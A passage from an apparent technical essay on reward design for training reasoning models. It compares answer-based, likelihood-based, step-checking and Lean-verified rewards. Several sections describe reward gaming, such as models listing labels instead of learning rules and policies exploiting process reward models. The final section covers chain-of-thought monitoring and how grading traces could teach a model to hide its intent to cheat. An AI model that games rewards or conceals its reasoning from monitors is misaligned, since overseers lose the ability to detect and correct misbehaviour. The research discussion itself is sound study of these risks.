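| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Outcome reward from a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – | – |

Countdown is the most informative of these tasks about divergent solutions, because the answer is an expression and several expressions can be correct. For example, from 19, 11, 48 and 6, a policy can write 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) or 48/(19 − 11 − 6). Both equal 24, which a critic can confirm by evaluating them. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the critic evaluates both expressions before choosing. RARO came within 3.3 points of the checker on this task, which suggests that it didn't heavily penalise correct expressions that differed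 from the expert's.

The gap to the checker is larger on DeepMath, at 8.7 points for this model and 9.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem from scratch, which makes the critic's task much harder.

### When the answer is a long text

The policy has much less freedom when the task is to write a poem. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a short prompt for each. The policy can plan its poem in any way, since the critic doesn't see the plan. But the critic does see the poem's form, images and order of ideas, and can use any of them to tell the policy's poem from the expert's.

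The tie option also gives little protection for poetry, where Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for a tie to 0.5. A random guess earns the same on average, so a critic that can identify the expert's poem even slightly better than chance earns more by choosing. Two poems on the same theme nearly always differ enough to make this possible. The critic is therefore rewarded, like a discriminator, for separating expert texts from policy texts, and a good poem in a style the experts rarely use can lose reward for being unusual.

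The same would happen with proofs. If the problem asked for a proof that the first ten odd numbers sum to 100, the working in Traces A and B would be part of the answer. RARO's critic would compare a proof that uses pairs with one that uses squares, and if experts usually pair, it could increase its reward by picking the pairs. R-AIRL would have a similar problem. No two essays or proofs are identical, so an exact test for agreement would make every policy text a negative example, restoring the labels that the test was meant to replace.

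RARO still does much better than supervised fine-tuning on poems. But GPT-5's grades reflect only one standard of quality, and they don't measure how many styles the policy can write in. The rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated during training. Cai and colleagues say this may reflect several equally valid styles of poetry, but leave open how to tell that apart from harmful instability.

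### Scoring a trace by the answer it makes likely

Another approach does without a critic. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, let the policy write a trace $z$, then put the reference answer $y^\star$ in the place where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer at that point:

$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z).$$

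They call the method VeriFree. If only one string of text is a correct answer, its objective is the same as for an outcome reward, because the average outcome reward for a given trace is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^\star] = \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, z).$$

VeriFree calculates this average directly, which makes training less noisy. For example, if the policy would answer 100 after a certain trace 80% of the time, an outcome reward gives that trace 1 or 0 depending on which answer is sampled, while VeriFree always gives it 0.8.

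The method also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its trace, with a weight equal to the reward. Some earlier methods gave this training full weight. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that arrives at 7 apples when the answer is 6. Full weight would teach the policy to write 6 after working that leads to 7, whereas VeriFree gives such a trace little weight.

This reward does not depend on the expert's route. Traces A and B both make the answer 100 almost certain, so both score close to 1, while Trace C leads to 90 and scores close to 0. However, the reward depends on the exact text of the reference answer. If the reference is 8/5, and a sound trace leads the policy to write 1.6 70% of the time and 8/5 30% of the time, the trace earns only 0.3, even though both answers are correct.

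Penalising the answer's wording can also penalise the route, because different methods often produce different forms of the same answer. For example, a student can integrate $2\sin x\cos x$ by substituting $u = \sin x$, which gives $\sin^2 x + C$, or by substituting $u = \cos x$, which gives $-\cos^2 x + C$. Both are correct, since $\sin^2 x$ and $-\cos^2 x$ differ by a constant. But if the reference answer is $\sin^2 x + C$, the policy is very unlikely to produce it after a trace that substitutes $u = \cos x$, so that trace gets almost no reward. VeriFree would then train the policy to avoid a sound method, even though the reference answer doesn't specify which method to use.

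Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes a single correct string, but report that one reference answer is enough for good results even when others are valid. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, their 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9%, and the same model trained with a separate language model as checker scored 47.0%. But MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so its scores can't show whether the model has lost other ways of expressing an answer.

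### Averaging over the words of the answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single unexpected token can make it very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean instead. In its example, the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55.

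When the reward is the mean probability of the reference answer's words, a trace that would have led to a synonym for the first word loses only that word's share of the score. The reward therefore penalises differences in wording less, especially in longer answers. But it also penalises wrong traces less, because later words are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. If the reference is "the Treaty of Versailles", "of" is likely after "the Treaty" whatever the trace concluded.

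Yu and colleagues try to remove such effects by subtracting a baseline $r'$, which is the score of the reference answer when the policy writes no trace at all:

$$\hat r = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\bigr).$$

All traces for the same question have the same baseline, so subtracting it wouldn't by itself change how they compare within a group, but the lower limit of 0 does. For instance, a policy might give the answer "No" a probability of 0.6 without any reasoning. A sound trace that leads it towards "Quantum physics is not deterministic" could lower the probability of "No" to 0.3. The reward would then be 0, the same as for a trace that concludes "Yes".

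When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 33.5% on a test of applying scientific theorems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on a set of quantitative science questions. Removing the baseline lowered accuracy by less than 3 points on each. RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven tests, compared with 52.6% for an outcome reward with handwritten rules and 49.4% for VeriFree. Yu and colleagues ran VeriFree themselves because its original results were for different models.

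They also compared the rewards with human judgements of correctness, on 50 questions from general subjects with eight responses each. The handwritten rules ranked a correct response above a wrong one only 61% of the time, mainly because they rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. A trained checking model did so 69% of the time, and the mean probability did better than both, even when computed by a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. So although the reward depends on the reference's wording, it can penalise correct answers in other wordings less than a strict rule does.

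### Giving credit to equivalent answers

VeriFree and RLPR discard the policy's own answer when they compute the reward. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, keep it, and estimate how closely it goes together with the reference answer. The policy writes $M$ solutions $s_1, \dots, s_M$ to a question $q$. The reward for an answer $a$, with reference answer $a^\star$, is then

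$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j, q)\,\pi_\theta(a^\star \mid s_j, q)}{\sum_{j} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j, q)}.$$

This is the average probability of the reference answer across the solutions, with more weight on solutions that make the answer $a$ likely. An answer scores well if the solutions that tend to lead to it also tend to lead to the reference answer.

In one of their examples, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". The numbers below are invented to show the calculation for three solutions.

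| | "No" | "It is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after solution 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Probability after solution 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Probability after solution 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Conditional expectation reward | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Exact-match reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two correct answers score the same because the same solutions could lead to either. This removes most of the penalty on wording.

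The method doesn't help when each form of the answer comes from its own route, as with the integral. Suppose a solution that substitutes $\sin x$ gives a probability of 0.95 to $\sin^2 x + C$ and 0.03 to $-\cos^2 x + C$, while one that substitutes $\cos x$ reverses these probabilities. The reward is then 0.92 for the answer that matches the reference and 0.06 for the other, although both are correct. So the method allows for different wording at the end of familiar working, but it can still penalise a different route that leads to its own form of the answer.

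Wrong answers can also earn partial credit. When the correct count was 14, an answer of 13 scored 0.313 and an answer of 94 scored almost 0. Xiao and colleagues present this partial credit as a useful sign of how close an answer is, but a policy that always miscounts by one could earn it without ever answering correctly.

They also prove that the average reward over all the policy's answers equals the probability that it writes the reference answer exactly. The average can therefore reach its maximum of 1 only if the policy always uses the reference's wording. In practice, each update treats the current rewards as fixed, so in the quantum example the update would hardly favour "No" over the longer answer.

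Xiao and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on general or mathematical questions and averaged their accuracy over the same six tests.

| Reward | General questions, 4B | General questions, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 49.5% | 40.5% | 44.7% |
| Handwritten rules | 47.6% | 51.7% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| VeriFree | 44.9% | 48.4% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
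| Conditional expectation | 48.7% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 50.8% |
| Conditional expectation and rules | 49.0% | 52.5% | 48.2% | 51.4% |

Comparing exact match with handwritten rules is a good measure of how much a penalty on wording lowers performance. Both rewards check the answer, but the rules also accept equivalent mathematical expressions. After training on mathematics, the smaller model scored 7.2 points higher with the rules than with exact match, and the larger model scored 6.4 points higher. On the four mathematics tests alone, the differences were 5.0 and 8.1 points.

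Conditional expectation recovers nearly all of this loss without any handwritten rules, and on general questions it does slightly better than the rules. It takes more compute, because the policy has to evaluate each distinct answer after every sampled solution. With 16 solutions, training the smaller model on general questions took 67 hours, compared with 45 for exact match. With four solutions, it took 56 hours and still averaged 48.0%.

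VeriFree does worse here than in its own paper, as it did in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Both teams were testing it against their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully. But Yu and colleagues point out that VeriFree leaves out training questions whose reference answers are longer than seven tokens, so the results in its own paper come from answers with little room for different wording.

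### Starting from part of the expert's solution

A policy that almost never reaches the right answer learns little from an answer check, even one that accepts many wordings. Training can start the policy partway through the expert's solution and gradually move the starting point back to the beginning. The policy then gets help from the expert's route without being rewarded for following it.

Starting the policy partway through the expert's solution can help a lot. If a solution needs ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts, and less than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct solution. If it starts after the expert's seventh step, it succeeds once in eight attempts, and about 66% of groups contain a correct solution. Deng and colleagues measured a gain of about two points over a plain outcome reward.

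The reward has no divergence penalty, but the expert's opening still affects which methods the policy practises. After "Pair 1 with 19, 3 with 17", the policy will nearly always continue with pairs. By the time it has to start from the problem alone, it might succeed 90% of the time with pairing but only 40% of the time with the rule about squares, so an outcome reward would favour pairing.

A policy trained this way could therefore lose the rule about squares even though every correct use of it earned full reward. Taking the opening steps from several experts who use different methods would spread practice more evenly across those methods, but most collections have only one solution per problem.

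## Correct conclusions reached by unsound reasoning

A policy can reach the expert's conclusion without reasoning well. Trace D guesses 100, a round number near 95, and passes the answer-agreement test just as A and B do. The main objection to rewarding conclusions is based on cases like this.

Its first premise, that unsound steps can end in a right answer, is plainly true. The answer can be a guess, or errors can cancel. For example, a trace that sums the odd numbers from 1 to 19 in pairs can contain 1 + 19 = 18 and 3 + 17 = 22, add the other three pairs correctly, and still reach 100.

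A reward for correct answers reinforces such traces. If the policy writes A, B, C and D as one group, the guess gets the same positive advantage as the two sound solutions, because only C has a wrong answer.

The objection also requires that reasoning reinforced in this way fail on new problems. For example, guessing a round number will not give 144, the sum of the first twelve odd numbers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known case of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, which works only while the coin stays there.

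All of this is true of some traces, but it is a reason to reject answer rewards only if training on them makes unsound reasoning more common overall, or at least leaves a lot of it in place.

### What an answer reward does on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer rewards favour sound reasoning even though they never look at it. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's traces that are sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for an unsound one. The mean reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Subtracting this from $\alpha$ and from $\beta$, then dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$, gives the average advantages in a large group:

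$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one. The table shows the case where 30% of traces are sound, sound traces always reach the correct conclusion, and unsound traces reach it 20% of the time.

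| Trace | Share of all traces | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 30% | +1.13 |
| Unsound, right answer | 14% | +1.13 |
| Unsound, wrong answer | 56% | −0.89 |

Unsound traces have an average advantage of −0.48, so training discourages them overall. However, unsound traces that reach the correct answer get the same advantage as sound ones, and they account for about a third of all correct answers.

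Whether these traces survive training depends on how consistently their unsound reasoning reaches correct answers. Guessing works on only some problems, so it earns little reward over a varied collection. A shortcut that works on every training problem has a $\beta$ of 1, and an answer reward does not discourage it. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail in this way, and suggest that learning from human feedback may then be necessary.

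Gupta and Joshi describe a real shortcut of this kind in a logic benchmark where the task is to find a general rule behind labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels are correct. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on as many as 74% of the hard tasks. The objection fully holds here, because a list can't classify an example that isn't on it.

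### Counting sound traces among right answers

Untrained models sometimes overtake trained ones when both get thousands of attempts, and lucky answers could explain part of that. Wen and colleagues tested this explanation with a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) A solution counts only if its answer is right and its trace is both accurate and complete. If $s$ of $n$ sampled solutions meet these conditions, the score for the problem is

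$$1 - \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the chance that $k$ solutions drawn from the $n$ include at least one good one. Ordinary pass@k has the same formula, with the number of right answers in place of $s$. Suppose that 4 of 16 solutions have the right answer, but only one of those four reasons soundly. With $k = 4$, pass@k is 73% and CoT-Pass@K is 25%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with a version trained on answer rewards. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each reasoning trace several times, and the researchers checked its verdicts on some of the hardest problems by hand.

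On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the untrained model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the untrained model's data cutoff. The difference was much smaller on two easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

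This is good evidence that lucky answers inflate pass@k for untrained models, but much weaker evidence that answer rewards preserve variety, because one sound solution to each problem is enough for a full score, even if every solution uses the same method.

The result also depends on the judge. A trace must be complete as well as accurate, so a correct but terse solution can fail. Training on answers tends to make traces longer, so some of the trained model's lead may come from writing out more steps. The judge can also accept flawed traces, which helps the untrained model. If 20 of that model's 1,024 attempts reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed traces, there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one of them.

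Wen and colleagues tried three rules for combining the verdicts, and the trained model still scored well when every verdict had to be favourable. Combining verdicts helps with random errors, but repeated verdicts from one model probably share many of their mistakes. Different models also share mistakes when used as judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provide only about as much evidence as two independent votes.

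In their own training run, Wen and colleagues tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps onward. But after 180 steps, when the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

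The advantage formula helps explain why flaws persist. Once every answer in a group is right, every advantage is zero, so an answer reward can't remove the flawed traces that remain. The objection is therefore wrong about the general direction of training, but it is right that some unsound reasoning survives.

### When the conclusion carries no information

On some tasks, an answer reward can barely distinguish sound reasoning from unsound reasoning. For example, a question that asks for a proof that the first ten odd numbers sum to 100 already contains the conclusion. Any text that ends in "so the sum is 100" matches the expert's conclusion, including the guess in Trace D.

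Multiple-choice problems are a milder case. Suppose a policy can soundly solve 40% of the problems and guesses at the rest. The table shows how many of its correct answers are guesses.

| Form of the answer | Right answers | Share of right answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One of three options | 60% | 33% |
| One of four options | 55% | 27% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 40.1% | 0.1% |

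Repeated attempts make this worse. With four options, a policy that only guesses has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

Open-ended advice has a different problem, since there may be no single conclusion to agree with. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that creative writing and complex agent tasks can have several valid outcomes, whose quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences. Advisers can also reach the same conclusion without reasoning equally well. Two advisers may both recommend selling a house, one after looking at the owner's debts and the other because of a rumour about interest rates.

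An expert's reasoning adds a lot in these cases. For the proof, it provides all of the demonstration's value, because it shows that a sound argument exists and gives a grader specific claims to check. For a multiple-choice question, it shows which facts decide between the options. In advice, it shows what the expert thought worth considering, such as a patient's allergies before prescribing penicillin.

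### From "the route matters" to "copy the expert's route"

The objection to answer rewards was that they ignore soundness, but this alone does not show that the policy should follow the expert's route. A step's soundness depends on its relation to what comes before it, not on whether an expert took the same step. Even if unsound routes deserve less reward, it follows that unfamiliar routes do too only if we also assume that closeness to the expert is the best available sign of soundness.

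That premise can be true for a weak policy, but it fails badly for the four traces. The word-overlap score ranked Trace C, the copy with false sums, far above Trace B, and gave B nearly the same score as the lucky guess in Trace D. Answer rewards were supposed to be worse because of this same failure.

The objection that unsound reasoning can reach a correct conclusion supports a reward that checks each step. The expert's solution is better used as evidence than as the standard for every other solution. It can supply intermediate results, show which checks are compulsory, and provide material for corrupted examples.

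### Learned step checkers

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer for mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step* followed in 2023. The usual tool is a *process reward model*, a language model trained to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is correct. A developer can score the solution by the lowest of these probabilities or by their product. A good process reward model would accept A and B, reject C at the first false sum, and reject D at "it should be a round number".

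The model's quality depends on where its labels come from. People can label steps by hand, but this is slow and not always reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection, are wrong.

The cheaper method is to have a policy complete the solution several times from a given step, and to score the step by how often the completions reach the right answer. This can again penalise sound steps and reward unsound ones. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer 90% of the time after starting to pair the numbers, as in A, but only 40% of the time after starting with the rule about squares, as in B. The opening steps then score 0.9 and 0.4, although both are sound. Trace D's guess may score higher than either, if more than 90% of the completions from it end at 100.

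A learned checker's scores can also depend on wording, whatever labels it was trained on. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its responses. A checker that gives familiar phrasing higher scores will probably mark down some sound steps in an unfamiliar method, since a new method usually involves new wording.

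Another result in the survey is consistent with this, though it concerns a checker that judges solutions without a reference, not step scores in particular. The checker rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Difficulty isn't the same as unfamiliarity, though, and the results aren't broken down by solution method. Researchers could measure the penalty directly by scoring sound solutions that use several kinds of strategy but are all written in the same style.

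Policies can also exploit these models. When researchers used a process reward model to score whole outcomes, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 71% to 31% on grade-school word problems. A learned step checker's scores are reasonable evidence of whether reasoning is sound, but training a policy to maximise them is risky.

### Formal proofs and VeriLogic

A formal proof checker avoids most of these difficulties. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user writes a statement and a proof, and a small program accepts the proof only if it establishes the statement under fixed logical rules. The program does not compare the proof with what experts usually write, so it does not penalise a proof for diverging from expert solutions. It accepts an inductive proof of the rule about squares, and also one in which differences of squares cancel.

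*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a training reward on Lean. Each problem consists of some facts and rules in ordinary language and a proposition that the policy must judge true, false or unknown. Every response has three parts: an argument for the proposition with a Lean proof of it, an argument against it with a Lean proof of its negation, and an argument that the information isn't sufficient to decide.

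The whole response gets an advantage $A^{G}$ based on its final answer and format. Each part $r$ also gets its own advantage $A^{L}_{r}$, based on whether its judgement is right, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether it is consistent with the rest. A token inside part $r$ then receives

$$A = A^{G} + \lambda A^{L}_{r},$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight. A response with the right answer and a broken proof can therefore gain from its answer while the part with the broken proof loses some of that gain.

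The table gives average accuracy over six sets of logic problems for an 8-billion-parameter model. All rows except the first include a Lean translation of the problem.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary language only | 80.70% |
| Untrained | 90.00% |
| Trained on random rewards | 91.94% |
| Trained on answers and format | 92.70% |
| Trained on answers, format and separate parts | 93.67% |
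| Same, with up to three repairs of failed proofs | 96.53% |

Translating the problem helped more than any reward did. Rewarding the parts scored only 0.97 points higher than rewarding the answer, and with 1,700 test questions, chance could produce a difference of about that size. The policy trained on random rewards, which carried no information about the answers, also finished within a point of the one trained on correct answers.

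There is better evidence that rewarding the parts separately has some effect. When Chen and colleagues swapped the advantages of the arguments for and against, accuracy fell to 72.75%. When they spread each part's advantage over the entire response, accuracy was 90.76%, which was lower than when they rewarded only the answer. So rewarding steps can reduce accuracy if the reward is applied to the wrong text.

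But all these figures measure final answers, not how many of the correct ones rested on sound reasoning. With repairs, the share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4%, which still leaves many attempts without a valid proof. These failures can't be counted as unsound traces, because a policy can reason well and still fail to write a proof in Lean. Nothing formally checks the argument that a proposition is unknown, and a policy could reach that answer simply by failing to find a proof.

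Lean also can't check whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the original question. Gupta and Joshi report 4,833 findings from an audit of five collections of formal problems, some of them statements so empty that proving them shows nothing. Most advice, medicine and literary work has no formal version to check. Even in mathematics, an unusual method may be harder to write in Lean than a standard one, so a policy might still drift towards the standard method.

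### Keeping graders away from the trace

Checking the steps requires a grader that reads the trace, and this could make the trace less useful for monitoring even if the grader is accurate. Developers read traces to find out whether a model is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. If a grader penalises the written intention, the model can recover the lost reward by giving up cheating, but training may instead teach it to cheat without writing about it.

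The same could happen with ordinary mathematics. A policy could guess 100 and then write out the pairing argument because a grader rewards it. The trace would be sound but misleading about how the policy got its answer.

In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risks of a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats rigorous safety cases as a long-term aim. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders shouldn't be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Taken literally, this rules out process reward models, and discriminators that score the whole trace, for the reasoning it covers, but it allows rewards based only on the conclusion.

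Developers have sometimes broken this rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. OpenAI found that graders had read traces in some of its own training runs, but its analysis showed no clear damage to monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Limited exposure may therefore do little harm, but a reward that scores every trace throughout training would apply far more pressure.

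Hiding the trace may not be enough either. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its trace contains, although control is an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found that some rewards for traces can also make monitoring easier. They rewarded traces for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. Monitoring improved in all three models whose traces earlier training had made harder to monitor. So the danger depends on what the reward favours. But an informative trace need not be sound. The guess in Trace D is explicit, for example, so a monitor could easily predict the answer.

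A developer can reduce the conflict by separating private working from the submitted solution and scoring only the solution. OpenAI's example concerns the private working, where an intention to cheat would appear. A proof can instead be part of the submission, where Lean or a human grader can check every step. Deng and colleagues' step rewards already don't score the policy's monologue, but they compare the submitted step with the expert's instead of checking whether it is sound.

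The policy could still guess the answer privately and construct a valid proof afterwards. This doesn't matter to someone who only needs the proof, but it does to a developer who wants to predict how the policy will do on problems where nobody asks for one.
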